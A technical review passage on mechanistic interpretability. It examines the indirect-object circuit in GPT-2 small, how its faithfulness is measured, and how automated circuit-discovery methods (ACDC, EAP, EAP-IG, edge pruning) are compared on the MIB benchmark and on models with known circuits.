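The S-Inhibition Heads hardly attend to the first "John", so they must get its position from other heads. Path patching into their values identified two kinds of heads that act at the second "John". Duplicate Token Heads attend to the first "John", while Induction Heads attend to the word after it, "went". The Induction Heads depend on Previous Token Heads to find that word, because Previous Token Heads record at each position what the preceding token was.

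Patching these heads' outputs from sentences with altered positions produced at least 88% of the drop from patching the S-Inhibition Heads. Changing the repeated name but not its position produced less than 8% of that drop.

The table lists all seven groups, roughly in the order in which they act.

| Group | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2.2, 4.11 | At "went", record that the preceding word was "John" |
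| Duplicate Token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and pass on its position |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "John", attend to "went" and pass on the same position |
| S-Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At "to", copy this information into the Name Movers' queries |
| Name Mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At "to", attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative Name Mover | 10.7, 11.10 | At "to", attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
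| Backup Name Mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Do little unless the Name Movers are missing |

This explanation is much more detailed than a list of important heads, but it has gaps. Wang and colleagues did not work out how the Induction Heads produce information about position, or why the S-Inhibition Heads attend to the second "John". They also left the MLP blocks out of the analysis. Removing any single block after the first did little harm, but removing all the later blocks together lowered the logit difference to −1.1, so they do something essential that the circuit doesn't explain.

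### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues set three criteria for the circuit. F(C) is the average logit difference when they keep only the circuit C intact and replace every other head's output with its average over three-name prompts from the same template. F(M) is the average logit difference for the full model.

*Faithfulness* measures how closely the circuit's performance matches the model's, so |F(M) − F(C)| should be small. The difference was 0.46, or 13% of 3.56, so people usually quote the circuit's faithfulness as 87%.

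*Completeness* asks whether the circuit contains everything the model uses for the task. Suppose a model has two separate routes to the answer and either is enough. A circuit with one of them is perfectly faithful, but if we remove that route from both the circuit and the model, the circuit fails while the model carries on. Wang and colleagues therefore require that for every set K of heads in the circuit,

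|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

is small.

*Minimality* asks whether every head is necessary. For each head v, there should be some set K whose removal leaves v with visible work to do, so that

|F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|

is large. For example, with the other three S-Inhibition Heads gone, removing 8.10 lowers the logit difference from 1.01 to 0.24.

The circuit did worst on completeness. Its 26 heads form about 67 million possible sets K, so the researchers could only test a sample. When they removed random sets, or one whole group at a time, from both the circuit and the model, the two logit differences stayed close. But when they built sets one head at a time, choosing heads to widen the gap, it reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. Those sets mixed heads from several groups, and the researchers could not explain why removing them produced such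 a large gap.

In the minimality test, every head changed the result by at least 1% of the original logit difference. This rules out irrelevant heads, but the threshold is low, and two of the backup heads barely passed it, with changes of 0.04.

Choosing a circuit by faithfulness alone would have led to a worse one. The researchers also tested a simpler 13-head circuit that left out the backup heads, the negative heads and a few of the weaker heads. On faithfulness, it came within 0.1 of the full model, closer than the larger circuit did. Removing heads at random or in groups showed that the simpler circuit was less complete, although the worst-case search found similarly large gaps in both.

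They also used the circuit to predict that if the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, repeating the other name should make errors more common. To test this, they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the one that introduces the two names and the one in which John gives something away. The model then ranked "John" above "Mary", the correct answer, 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence was about John instead, the figure was 0.4%, so adding a sentence did not by itself cause the errors.

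This supports the idea that the model detects duplicates, but it doesn't test the roles of particular heads. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these prompts without the circuit. The S-Inhibition Heads also attended to the second "Mary", which the paper's analysis did not cover.

### Backup heads and self-repair

Wang and colleagues found the Backup Name Movers when they removed all three Name Movers to check that they hadn't missed any copies. The logit difference fell by only 5%. Heads that had previously contributed little began to raise the correct name's logit, and the negative heads lowered it less. One negative head, 10.7, began to raise it. The researchers classified the eight strongest new contributors outside the existing groups as backup heads. Four of these behaved much like Name Movers, while others attended to both names or favoured the subject.

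They guessed that the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages redundancy. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same kind of self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family that was trained without dropout. Dropout may still contribute in GPT-2 small, but self-repair doesn't require it. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that components sometimes fail during ordinary training too.

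On 1,209 factual prompts, McGrath and colleagues compared each layer's direct effect (what its own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer) with its total effect (how far that logit falls when they ablate the layer). For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller, although one would expect it to be at least as large because ablating a layer should also disrupt the later layers that use its output. When they ablated attention layer 18, for example, layer 20 contributed more than usual and replaced part of layer 18's lost contribution.

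When an attention layer in the middle of the model was ablated, later components restored about 70% of the lost logit. Some of this came from other attention layers taking over. The rest came from late MLP blocks, which normally lower the top answer's logit and lowered it less once the ablated layer stopped raising it. Towards the later layers, these MLP blocks accounted for almost all of the compensation, so a small ablation effect does not necessarily mean that the model has a spare copy of the component.

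If other components restore 70% of the loss, ablating a head that adds 1.0 to the logit of "Mary" lowers that logit by only 0.3. The head would then look less important than one that adds 0.5 but has no backup. McGrath and colleagues suggest that more important components are more likely to withstand ablation. If so, ranking components by single ablations works worst for the most important ones.

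Self-repair also helps explain why circuits tend to be incomplete. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues point out that when either of two connections is enough, a search for the smallest faithful circuit is likely to drop one. They searched for circuits both by breaking connections in a clean run and by restoring them in a corrupted one. The connections found only by restoring were mostly alternatives to each other. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, removing one such connection barely changed the output. Across their experiments, these alternatives typically linked backup paths for the same function.

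### How much the score depends on the test

The 87% figure comes from one method of removing the rest of the model. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, varied the method while keeping the circuit fixed. They chose this circuit as their main case study because it was the most studied in the literature.

Wang and colleagues described a set of connections between heads but tested it by keeping whole heads intact. Miller and colleagues kept only the specified connections and got substantially higher scores, with a median well over 100%. Their test best matches the original hypothesis, and scores that high suggest that the circuit leaves out something that works against the answer.

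Other choices also affected the score. Replacing the removed heads' outputs with values from a single three-name prompt instead of an average lowered it, as did ablating at every token position instead of only those the circuit specified. Averaging over more prompts raised it. The circuit scored higher when the subject's name came first ("When John and Mary went to the store, John…") than when it came second.

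The circuit's score also depends on whether the logit differences are averaged before or after computing the percentage. If the full model's logit differences on two prompts were 4 and 1 and the circuit's were 3 and 2, averaging first, as Wang and colleagues did, would give 2.5/2.5, or 100%. Computing a percentage for each prompt and then averaging would give (75% + 200%)/2, or 137.5%. Averaging first gives a perfect score here even though the circuit's logit difference is too low on one prompt and too high on the other.

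The real circuit's scores varied widely from prompt to prompt, with a few outliers reaching tens of thousands of percent, so its good average depends partly on errors in opposite directions cancelling out. The model may also handle different prompts in different ways. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which circuits traced separately for each prompt fell into families.

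Miller and colleagues treat the ablation as part of what defines the task, and they do not conclude that one method is correct. Replacing activations with their average over three-name prompts tests only how the model chooses between names. With zero ablation, the circuit would also have to include whatever leads the model to produce a name at all. On this view, "87% faithful" means little without a description of the ablation.

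### Prompts on which the circuit fails

In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the circuit's worst failures rather than its average performance. They compared the circuit's predictions with the model's using KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. They paired each of 1,000 ordinary prompts with each of 1,000 three-name prompts, making a million pairs. The three-name prompt in each pair supplied the outputs for everything outside the circuit.

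The worst pair combined "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to" with a three-name prompt about giving a drink in a garden. The full model predicted "Tiffany", while the circuit's top prediction was "them". All ten of the worst cases involved a basketball, a necklace or a kiss. The researchers suspect that romantic objects activate components outside the circuit, but that would not explain the basketball cases.

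This test is harsher than the original one because the two prompts could differ in object and place as well as names. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend this because, according to the published explanation, objects and places shouldn't matter. However, KL divergence covers the whole vocabulary, whereas Wang and colleagues only set out to explain the choice between two names. A circuit that outputs "them" might still rank the two names correctly.

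Their second test avoids both objections. With the object and place matched, the average divergence fell from 5.15 to 0.59. But in each of the ten worst cases they list, the circuit's top answer was the subject's name. In one, Stephen and Jacob have fun at a house, and Jacob then gives someone a necklace. The full model answered "Stephen", but the circuit answered "Jacob", with a logit at least 6.7 higher than for "Stephen".

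Such failures are rare. The divergence was below 2.5 in 99% of the matched pairs, and its maximum was 8.83. But the failures occur on ordinary sentences from the task the circuit is supposed to explain, and in them the circuit makes the mistake that its S-Inhibition Heads are supposed to prevent.

### Changing two heads at once

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that the indirect effect measured by activation patching also includes interactions with other components. Researchers often measure a head's effect once and assume it stays the same when other heads change. In this circuit, heads whose importance depends on the state of other heads can look irrelevant or more important than they are.

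Kadu and colleagues developed a direct test for this. A small example shows what the test has to detect. Let *a* be the change in an S-Inhibition Head's output and *b* the change in a Name Mover's, and suppose *b* normally equals *a*. One hypothesis is that the logit difference changes by *a* + *b*. Another adds an interaction term, *a*(*b* − *a*).

| Intervention | a | b | Without interaction | With interaction |
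|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Patch the Name Mover | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Patch the S-Inhibition Head, let the Name Mover recompute | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Patch the S-Inhibition Head, hold the Name Mover at its clean output | 2 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Patch both | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Patching one head at a time produces only the first three rows, where the hypotheses agree. They differ in the last two. Without the interaction, moving *b* from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the logit difference whether or not the S-Inhibition Head has changed, but with the interaction, it adds 3 once that head has changed.

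The four-point test runs the missing combinations and calculates

(both changed) − (only the S-Inhibition Head changed) − (only the Name Mover changed) + (neither changed)

where an unchanged head is held at its clean output. The result is zero if the Name Mover's effect carries over. In the example, it is 3 − 2 − 1 + 0 = 0 without the interaction and 1 − (−2) − 1 + 0 = 2 with it.

The 185 runs described earlier used pairs of whole attention layers in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B on five tasks. They measured how easily researchers could detect such an interaction, not whether the models contain one. The analysis was post hoc.

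Kadu and colleagues tested whether the circuit contains one by pairing each of the four S-Inhibition Heads with each of the three Name Movers on three prompts. Of the 36 combinations, 31 produced usable data, each with 256 pairs of altered outputs. The median result was the 2.62% reported earlier, or about 0.007 logits, and no result exceeded about 0.30 logits. On these prompts, the Name Mover's effect carried over almost unchanged.

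They could not have learned this from single patches. A cubic model fitted to the single-patch data predicted the four-point results with a median error of 7.45 logits, compared with 0.010 when assuming no interaction.

Kadu and colleagues then preregistered a replication with 24 new prompts from eight other templates. The interaction was below both of their size limits in all eight templates, although they had chosen those limits after seeing the first results. They had also planned a comparison with early heads that have no known role in the task. Most of the effects in those heads were too close to the computer's rounding error to measure reliably, so the comparison stayed unresolved and the finding still counts as exploratory.

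The test also bypasses the connection described in the original circuit, in which S-Inhibition Heads are supposed to change where the Name Movers attend, and therefore what they write. Kadu and colleagues forced the Name Mover's output to chosen values, so the S-Inhibition Heads could not change it. They found that the two outputs combine almost additively afterwards, and they note that this result neither tests nor contradicts the original account. They also did not pair the Name Movers with each other or with their backups, where self-repair makes a strong interaction most likely.

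## Comparing years in GPT-2 small: automated circuit search and its benchmark

Wang and colleagues chose every path patch by hand when they looked for the indirect-object circuit. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 connections between components, counting each head's query, key and value inputs separately, and larger models have millions. Researchers have therefore written programs to search for circuits. A convenient task for comparing these programs is continuing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year.

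### The circuit found by hand

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, generated 10,000 such sentences with different nouns and years. GPT-2 splits these years into two tokens, such as "17" and "32", so it only has to predict the last two digits. The researchers scored the model by the *probability difference*, which is the total probability of endings above the start year minus the total probability of the other endings. GPT-2 small averaged 81.7%. A model that always answered "99" would score even higher, so they also confirmed that the probabilities jump just after the start year.

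The counterfactual prompts change the last two digits of the start year to 01, as in "The war lasted from the year 1701 to the year 17". A component that normally favours years after 32 will then favour years after 01, many of which are wrong when the start year is 1732.

Path patching showed that MLP blocks 8 to 11 had the largest direct effects on the answer. An MLP block can't read earlier positions, so it depends on attention heads for the start year. The researchers found seven heads in layers 5 to 9 that attend to "32" and copy it to the final position. MLP blocks 9 and 10 then raise the logits of the years above 32, while block 11 seems to boost roughly the next 50 years.

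When everything outside this circuit received its input from the 1701 prompts, the probability difference was 72.7%, about 89% of the full model's. When only the circuit received the 1701 inputs, the difference fell to −36.6%, so the model put more probability on wrong years than on right ones.

### ACDC: testing one connection at a time

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), a program that automates the patching. A researcher still chooses the behaviour, the prompts and how finely to divide the model. ACDC then works as follows.

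1. Treat the whole model as the circuit, and save its activations on the 1701 prompts.
2. Begin at the output and move backwards through the components. At each component, take the incoming connections one at a time.
3. Replace what the connection carries with its value from the 1701 prompt, keep all earlier removals in place, and run the model.
4. Measure the KL divergence between the full model's predictions and the circuit's. If removing the connection raised the divergence by less than a threshold τ, drop it permanently. Otherwise, put it back.
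5. Stop after testing every connection. Those that remain are the circuit.

For example, ACDC replaces head 9.1's contribution to MLP block 9 with what the head would contribute if the start year were 1701. The block relies on this head for the start year, so the replacement should change the model's predictions, and ACDC should keep the connection.

In the run that Conmy and colleagues highlight, ACDC kept 68 of the roughly 32,000 connections. All 68 were in the hand-found circuit, and they included all five of its component types, but they made up only about a quarter of the 262 connections in the version used for comparison. That total depends on a judgement call. Connections into the heads' queries would have made up more than half of the circuit, so the researchers included only those from early MLP blocks.

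The result also depends heavily on the settings. Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC with many thresholds and measured how well it separated the connections in the hand-found circuit from the rest, on a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0.5. ACDC scored 0.853 with KL divergence but only 0.461 with the probability difference, the measure they had used in the 68-connection run. They made pessimistic assumptions about thresholds they hadn't tried, which may explain some of the low score.

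ACDC has trouble with the OR circuits described earlier. Suppose the output is min(x + y, 1), and both x and y are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the counterfactual one. If ACDC tests x first, removing it leaves the output at 1, so ACDC drops it. Removing y as well would take the output to 0, so ACDC keeps y. The resulting circuit is perfectly faithful but is missing one of its two inputs, and which one is missing depends on the order in which ACDC tests them. Conmy and colleagues confirmed this in a toy transformer. On the indirect-object task, ACDC also missed the Negative Name Mover Heads unless the threshold was very low, and then it included many heads that Wang and colleagues had not described.

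### Estimating all the effects from a gradient

ACDC needs a separate run of the model for each connection it tests. On the indirect-object task, one search took 8 minutes on a single GPU when the researchers treated each head as a unit, but some larger searches took hours.

*Attribution patching*, which the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda proposed in 2023, estimates the effects instead of measuring them. It uses gradients, the rates at which a score would change with small changes to each internal value. The backward pass, which is also used in training, computes these gradients. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) applied the method to connections and called it *edge attribution patching* (EAP).

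1. Run the model once on the 1732 prompt and once on the 1701 prompt, and save every component's output.
2. Do one backward pass from the 1732 run to get the gradient of the loss L at every component's input. Here, L can be the probability difference with its sign reversed.
3. For each connection from a component u to a later component v, calculate

   estimated change in L = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ)ᵀ ∇ᵥL

   where zᵤ is u's output on the 1732 prompt, z′ᵤ is its output on the 1701 prompt and ∇ᵥL is the gradient at v's input.
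4. Keep the k connections with the largest estimates, ignoring their signs.

Suppose switching prompts moves head 9.1's output by 2 units in a direction that raises the loss by 0.1 per unit at block 9's input. The estimated effect of that connection is then 2 × 0.1 = 0.2. The same two forward passes and one backward pass provide the numbers needed to estimate the effect of every other connection.

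Syed and colleagues compared EAP with ACDC on three tasks, including greater-than, by how well each recovered the hand-found circuits. EAP did better on two of the three and on average. This is surprising because, in a small model that completes Python documentation, EAP's estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the true patching effects and tended to be about twice as large as those effects. Syed and colleagues suggest using EAP to discard most connections and then running ACDC on the rest.

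### When the gradient is zero

EAP can miss important connections because it relies on a gradient, which only describes small changes, to estimate the effect of patching, which makes a large one. Suppose a connection carries a signal x and the model's score is min(x, 1), which rises with x until x reaches 1 and then stays flat. Let x be 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the counterfactual one. Patching the connection lowers the score from 1 to 0. But the gradient at x = 2 is zero, so EAP estimates the effect as (0 − 2) × 0 = 0 and ranks an essential connection last.

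Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, deal with this by averaging the gradient over several points between the two prompts, a technique called *integrated gradients*. Their method, EAP-IG, blends the embeddings of the two prompts in m steps, runs the model on each blend and calculates

estimated change in L = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ)ᵀ × average of ∇ᵥL over the m blends

With five steps, x in the example takes the values 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. The gradient is 1 at the first two points and 0 at the others, so its average is 0.4. The estimate is (0 − 2) × 0.4 = −0.8, close to the true change of −1.

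Averaging helps with the OR circuit too. Patching x or y alone has no effect, but both signals change together as the prompts blend, so each gets an estimate of −0.4. Averaging also makes KL divergence usable as the loss. Plain EAP can't use it because the divergence between the model and itself on the clean prompt is at its minimum, so every gradient, and therefore every estimate, is zero.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov tested whether the circuits were faithful, regardless of how much they overlapped with earlier ones. On greater-than, EAP-IG's smaller circuits scored about 0.1 higher on faithfulness than EAP's. On subject-verb agreement, EAP's circuits didn't work at all below 1,000 connections, partly because EAP underestimated the importance of the connection from the word embeddings to the first MLP block. But on the indirect-object task, both methods levelled off at a faithfulness of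 about 0.6, while circuits built from exact patching effects soon passed 0.8.

EAP-IG's estimates were not consistently closer to the true effects than EAP's. EAP-IG's advantage seems to come from getting the few most important connections right.

### Learning which connections to keep

ACDC makes each removal final before testing later connections, and EAP scores each connection as if all the others were intact. In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) instead freeze the model's weights, give every connection a mask (a number between 0 and 1), and adjust all the masks together.

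1. Feed each component a mixture of clean and counterfactual inputs. If the mask on a connection is m, the connection carries m × (clean value) + (1 − m) × (counterfactual value).
2. Calculate a loss with two parts: the KL divergence from the full model's predictions, and a penalty for having removed too few connections.
3. Use a backward pass to adjust all the masks slightly, and repeat with more prompts while gradually raising the share of connections to remove.
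4. At the end, round each mask to 0 or 1. The connections with a mask of 1 are the circuit.

For the greater-than task, Bhaskar and colleagues trained the masks on 150 examples and tested the circuit on 12,240 others, whereas earlier studies had usually searched and tested on the same examples. Edge pruning matched the full model's predictions considerably better than ACDC or EAP. On a varied version of the indirect-object task, the next-best method needed 2.65 times as many connections as edge pruning to reach the same faithfulness.

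The table compares the cost of the four methods in GPT-2 small for one batch of prompts.

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | Up to about 32,000, one per connection | None |
| EAP | 2 | 1 |
| EAP-IG with five steps | About 6 | 5 |
| Edge pruning | At least one per training step | One per training step |

Edge pruning also needs more memory, because each component receives its own mixture of earlier outputs and the program has to store those outputs separately. The number of passes it needs depends on the length of training rather than the number of connections, which makes it practical for larger models. Bhaskar and colleagues used it to study how CodeLlama-13B, a model with 3.88 million connections, evaluates Boolean expressions. The circuits they found matched the model's performance with about 0.04% of its connections, which still leaves roughly 1,500 to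 interpret.

### Why the field wanted a benchmark

These comparisons used different tasks and different measures of success. Early ones treated circuits found by hand as the correct answer, but people can miss connections or include unnecessary ones, and hand-found circuits exist for only a few tasks.

Overlap with a reference circuit can also be misleading. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov tested circuits on tasks they had not been built for. The circuits for naming a capital's country and for naming a word's category shared 58% of their combined components. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit had only 0.2 on the category task. The circuits for two variants of greater-than, one with prices and one with number sequences, overlapped only slightly more (64%), yet each worked well on the other's task.

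Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, therefore score circuits by running them. A second track of the benchmark covers methods for locating the variables of a proposed algorithm. The circuit track leaves out greater-than and uses four tasks:

- indirect-object identification
- addition and subtraction with numbers of up to two digits
- multiple-choice questions whose answers appear in the prompt, such as "A box is brown. What color is a box?"
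- school science questions from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), in an easy and a hard set

The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. The benchmark tests each model only on tasks it can do reasonably well, so GPT-2 small is tested only on the indirect-object task.

Every prompt is paired with fixed counterfactual prompts, because the choice of counterfactual largely determines what the circuit has to explain. The indirect-object counterfactual replaces the second mention of the subject with a third name, and the arithmetic one uses different numbers. Researchers can develop methods on public examples, but the leaderboard uses a private test set. For indirect objects, that set contains names and objects that don't appear in the public examples.

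### Two measures instead of one

Mueller and colleagues noticed that some researchers used faithfulness to find the components that help the model perform the task, while others used it to find every component that affects the task, including those that make performance worse, such as the Negative Name Mover Heads.

The benchmark has a separate measure for each aim. Both start from the faithfulness formula given earlier, with the logit difference as the metric. Let f(k) be the faithfulness of a method's circuit when it may keep a share k of the model's connections. Then

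CPR = ∫₀¹ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(k)| dk

CPR, the *integrated circuit performance ratio*, is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. CMD, the *integrated circuit-model distance*, is the area between the curve and 1, and zero is best. Mueller and colleagues approximate these areas by measuring faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and joining the points with straight lines.

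Suppose one method's circuits have a faithfulness of 1.5 at nearly every size, and another's have 0.9. The first method gets a CPR of 1.5 and a CMD of 0.5, and the second gets a CPR of 0.9 and a CMD of 0.1. The first does better on CPR because its circuits favor the right answer more strongly than the model does. CMD is the more relevant measure for explaining how the model behaves.

Scoring circuits of many sizes avoids choosing an arbitrary threshold, but it gives small circuits very little weight. Circuits with less than 1% of the connections account for 1% of either score, while those with more than half account for half of it. The circuit ACDC found for greater-than had 68 connections, about 0.2% of the model's total. A method could therefore have an excellent CMD and still be bad at finding circuits small enough for a person to study.

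### Which methods score best

The table gives results for the indirect-object task in two models. "Exact patching" measures the effect of each connection separately, without ACDC's step-by-step removal. Uniform gradient sampling is a mask-learning method related to edge pruning. The node-level method scores the neurons in each component's output instead of the connections between components.

| Method | CMD, GPT-2 small | CMD, Qwen-2.5 | CPR, GPT-2 small | CPR, Qwen-2.5 |
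|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 2.30 | 1.21 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 1.20 | 0.26 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 1.85 | 1.63 |
| Uniform gradient sampling | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Node-level integrated gradients | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.29 |
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.25 | 0.28 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG does best on average. It has a large lead on CPR, averaging 1.56 across the 11 model-task pairs to EAP's 0.93. Its lead on CMD is smaller, with an average of 0.068 to EAP's 0.075, and EAP did slightly better on the hard science questions. A version of EAP-IG that blends activations at each layer instead of the embeddings had the best CMD on several tasks but did much worse on the science questions in Llama.

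Mask learning does well on CMD. Its CPR is close to 1 because it trains circuits to match the model, not outperform it. However, it ran out of memory on the two larger models. Node-level circuits do badly, probably because keeping a component means keeping all its outgoing connections, which quickly uses up the allowed number of connections.

Exact patching measures the effects that EAP and EAP-IG estimate, yet in Qwen it did much worse than either on CMD. Mueller and colleagues offer two possible reasons: they had to run it on fewer examples, and the effect of removing one connection may not predict the effect of removing thousands at once. The OR circuit is an extreme case of the second problem. More accurate estimates of single-patch effects will therefore not necessarily produce better circuits.

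### The 2025 shared task

BlackboxNLP, an annual workshop on analyzing language models, held a competition based on the benchmark. Three teams entered eight methods in the circuit track (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*).

Mondorf and colleagues combined existing methods in three ways. One version averaged the scores from EAP and two forms of EAP-IG, another used EAP-IG's scores as the starting masks for edge pruning, and a hybrid averaged all four sets of scores. The hybrid reached a CPR of 2.43 on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG alone.

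Nikankin and colleagues kept EAP-IG's scores but changed how they selected connections. Some connections seemed to help on one sample of prompts and hurt on another, so they filtered these out. They also reserved a fixed share of each circuit for connections with positive effects. Their method was among the best on CMD for most of the pairs they entered, but on multiple-choice questions in Llama it did worse than plain EAP, scoring 0.45 compared with 0.09.

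Brunello and colleagues scored whole paths from input to output. Their CMD on indirect objects was 0.02 in GPT-2 small, a favourite model in the field, but 0.57 in Qwen, so their success did not carry over even to another small model. Arad and colleagues found no clear winner among the entries, many of which covered only a few of the model-task pairs. The organisers did not compare running times.

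### Results since the shared task

New methods continue to use the benchmark. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) tested RelP, a replacement for integrated gradients, on the five Llama tasks. RelP had the best CMD on three and the second best on the other two. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) reports that a different kind of method scores comparably to EAP and EAP-IG. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) trains a neural network on models with labelled circuits and applies it to new models, to try to avoid starting each search from scratch. Its results are preliminary and do not show that it beats the existing methods.

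Bayat Makou and colleagues compared EAP-IG with ACDC at the same circuit sizes in Pythia, a family of open models. In models with more than 160 million parameters, EAP-IG's circuits recovered 2–15% of the model's accuracy, while ACDC's recovered 79–99%. Picking the highest-scoring connections can produce a circuit with no complete route for information from the prompt to the answer. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov had partly avoided this problem by building circuits outwards from the output, always adding the highest-scoring connection that touched the existing circuit. The benchmark's EAP-IG baseline takes the highest-scoring connections directly, but a broken circuit at the smallest sizes would hardly affect the baseline's CMD.

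EAP-IG remains in regular use. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, used it to study why models predict a person after "The bridge was inspected by the" but a thing after "The bridge was flooded by the". To reach 85% faithfulness, they needed 1.74% of the connections in Qwen 3 4B and between 7% and 13% in GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 4B. Searches on three samples of prompts found largely the same circuits, and random circuits of the same size recovered almost nothing. But the circuits worked unevenly on related tests of animacy, so they were partly specific to the prompts used to find them.

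Even a perfect CMD would not show whether the search had picked the right circuit, which researchers can check only in models whose circuits they already know. It also would not explain how the circuit works. Hanna, Liu and Variengien had to examine what each head and MLP block did before they could describe how the circuit compares years. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) notes that this step still depends largely on people, although researchers have begun to test whether AI agents can do it.

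## Models with known circuits: do faithfulness scores choose the right one?

Researchers can obtain a model with a known circuit by writing a mechanism into the weights or by training a model until it follows a mechanism they have chosen. Training produces a more realistic network but gives less certainty about which mechanism it uses.

### Compiling a program into a transformer

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, presented a compiler that turns a short program into transformer weights. The programs use RASP, a language whose instructions correspond to the parts of a transformer. Their main example computes, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x":

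1. At each position, set is_x to 1 if the token is "x" and to 0 otherwise.
2. At each position, average is_x over all the positions so far.

For the input "xacx", is_x takes the values 1, 0, 0, 1, and the output is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. Tracr turns the first instruction into an MLP block because it works on each position separately, and the second into an attention head because it moves information between positions. Tracr reserves separate dimensions of the residual stream for each variable, picks a hand-designed block for each instruction, arranges the blocks in layers and writes out the weights. The stream here has 14 dimensions: 12 for the input, one for is_x and one for the answer.

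This model's circuit is already known, so a search method is wrong if it leaves out the connection from the MLP block to the attention head.

But compiled models are very different from trained ones. Most of their weights are zero, and every variable has its own dimensions, whereas trained networks seem to store many features in overlapping directions. Lindner and colleagues therefore treat a test on compiled models as a minimum bar for a method.

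They also trained the models to work with a narrower residual stream, to try to make them more realistic. The "x" counter still worked with six dimensions. A compressed sorting model was almost perfectly accurate too, but its layer outputs no longer matched the original's (their average cosine similarity was about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction). The researchers had frozen the layers' weights and trained the model to match the original layer outputs, but it had apparently begun to store each item's target position as a single number instead of giving every possible position its own dimension. After that change, the sorting program no longer described the model exactly.

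### Training a model to follow a chosen circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, kept control of the mechanism during training. They produced 86 small transformers, 85 based on Tracr programs and one on a simplified version of the indirect-object circuit. For each, they decided which component should carry out each step, then trained the transformer with three goals:

- Behaviour: the model gives the right output when nobody intervenes.
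- Interchange: an interchange intervention on any step has the same effect in the program and the transformer.
- Strictness: when a component with no assigned step takes its activation from another input, the output stays correct.

An earlier training method lacked the strictness goal. To see why that goal matters, suppose a model should compute 3x + 2 in one component, but two unassigned components also add x and −x. These cancel, so the model passes the first two tests. Only changing one of those two components by itself reveals that the output depends on it.

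After training, the models' weights were distributed much like those of ordinarily trained models. Removing the components that ACDC rejected also affected their accuracy in a way closer to ordinary models than to compiled ones. But these models are tiny (the indirect-object model has six layers with four heads each), and each performs only one task, whereas a language model uses the same components for a great many tasks.

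The circuits are also less certain than compiled ones, because the strictness goal uses only resampling, which can't detect a component that always adds the same amount. In one of the 16 models that Gupta and colleagues examined most closely, zeroing a typical component outside the circuit changed the output on 75% of inputs. They suggest that the circuits may not be entirely correct, but note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable.

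On these 16 models, ACDC and EAP-IG recovered the known circuits about equally well, while plain EAP did poorly, possibly because the models' gradients were very small. Mueller and colleagues trained a similar model on the indirect-object task. On that model, exact patching scored 0.28 at separating the circuit's connections from the rest, worse than a random ranking (0.44), although it had the best CMD of any method (0.02) in GPT-2 small. The comparison is only suggestive because the models differ, but it gives a reason to doubt that a method with good faithfulness scores also finds the right connections.

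### Statistical tests of six circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the usual requirements on a circuit into three strict tests.

In the equivalence test, the circuit and the full model should each do better on about half of the prompts. A circuit fails if there is enough evidence that it beats the model on fewer than 40% or more than 60% of them.

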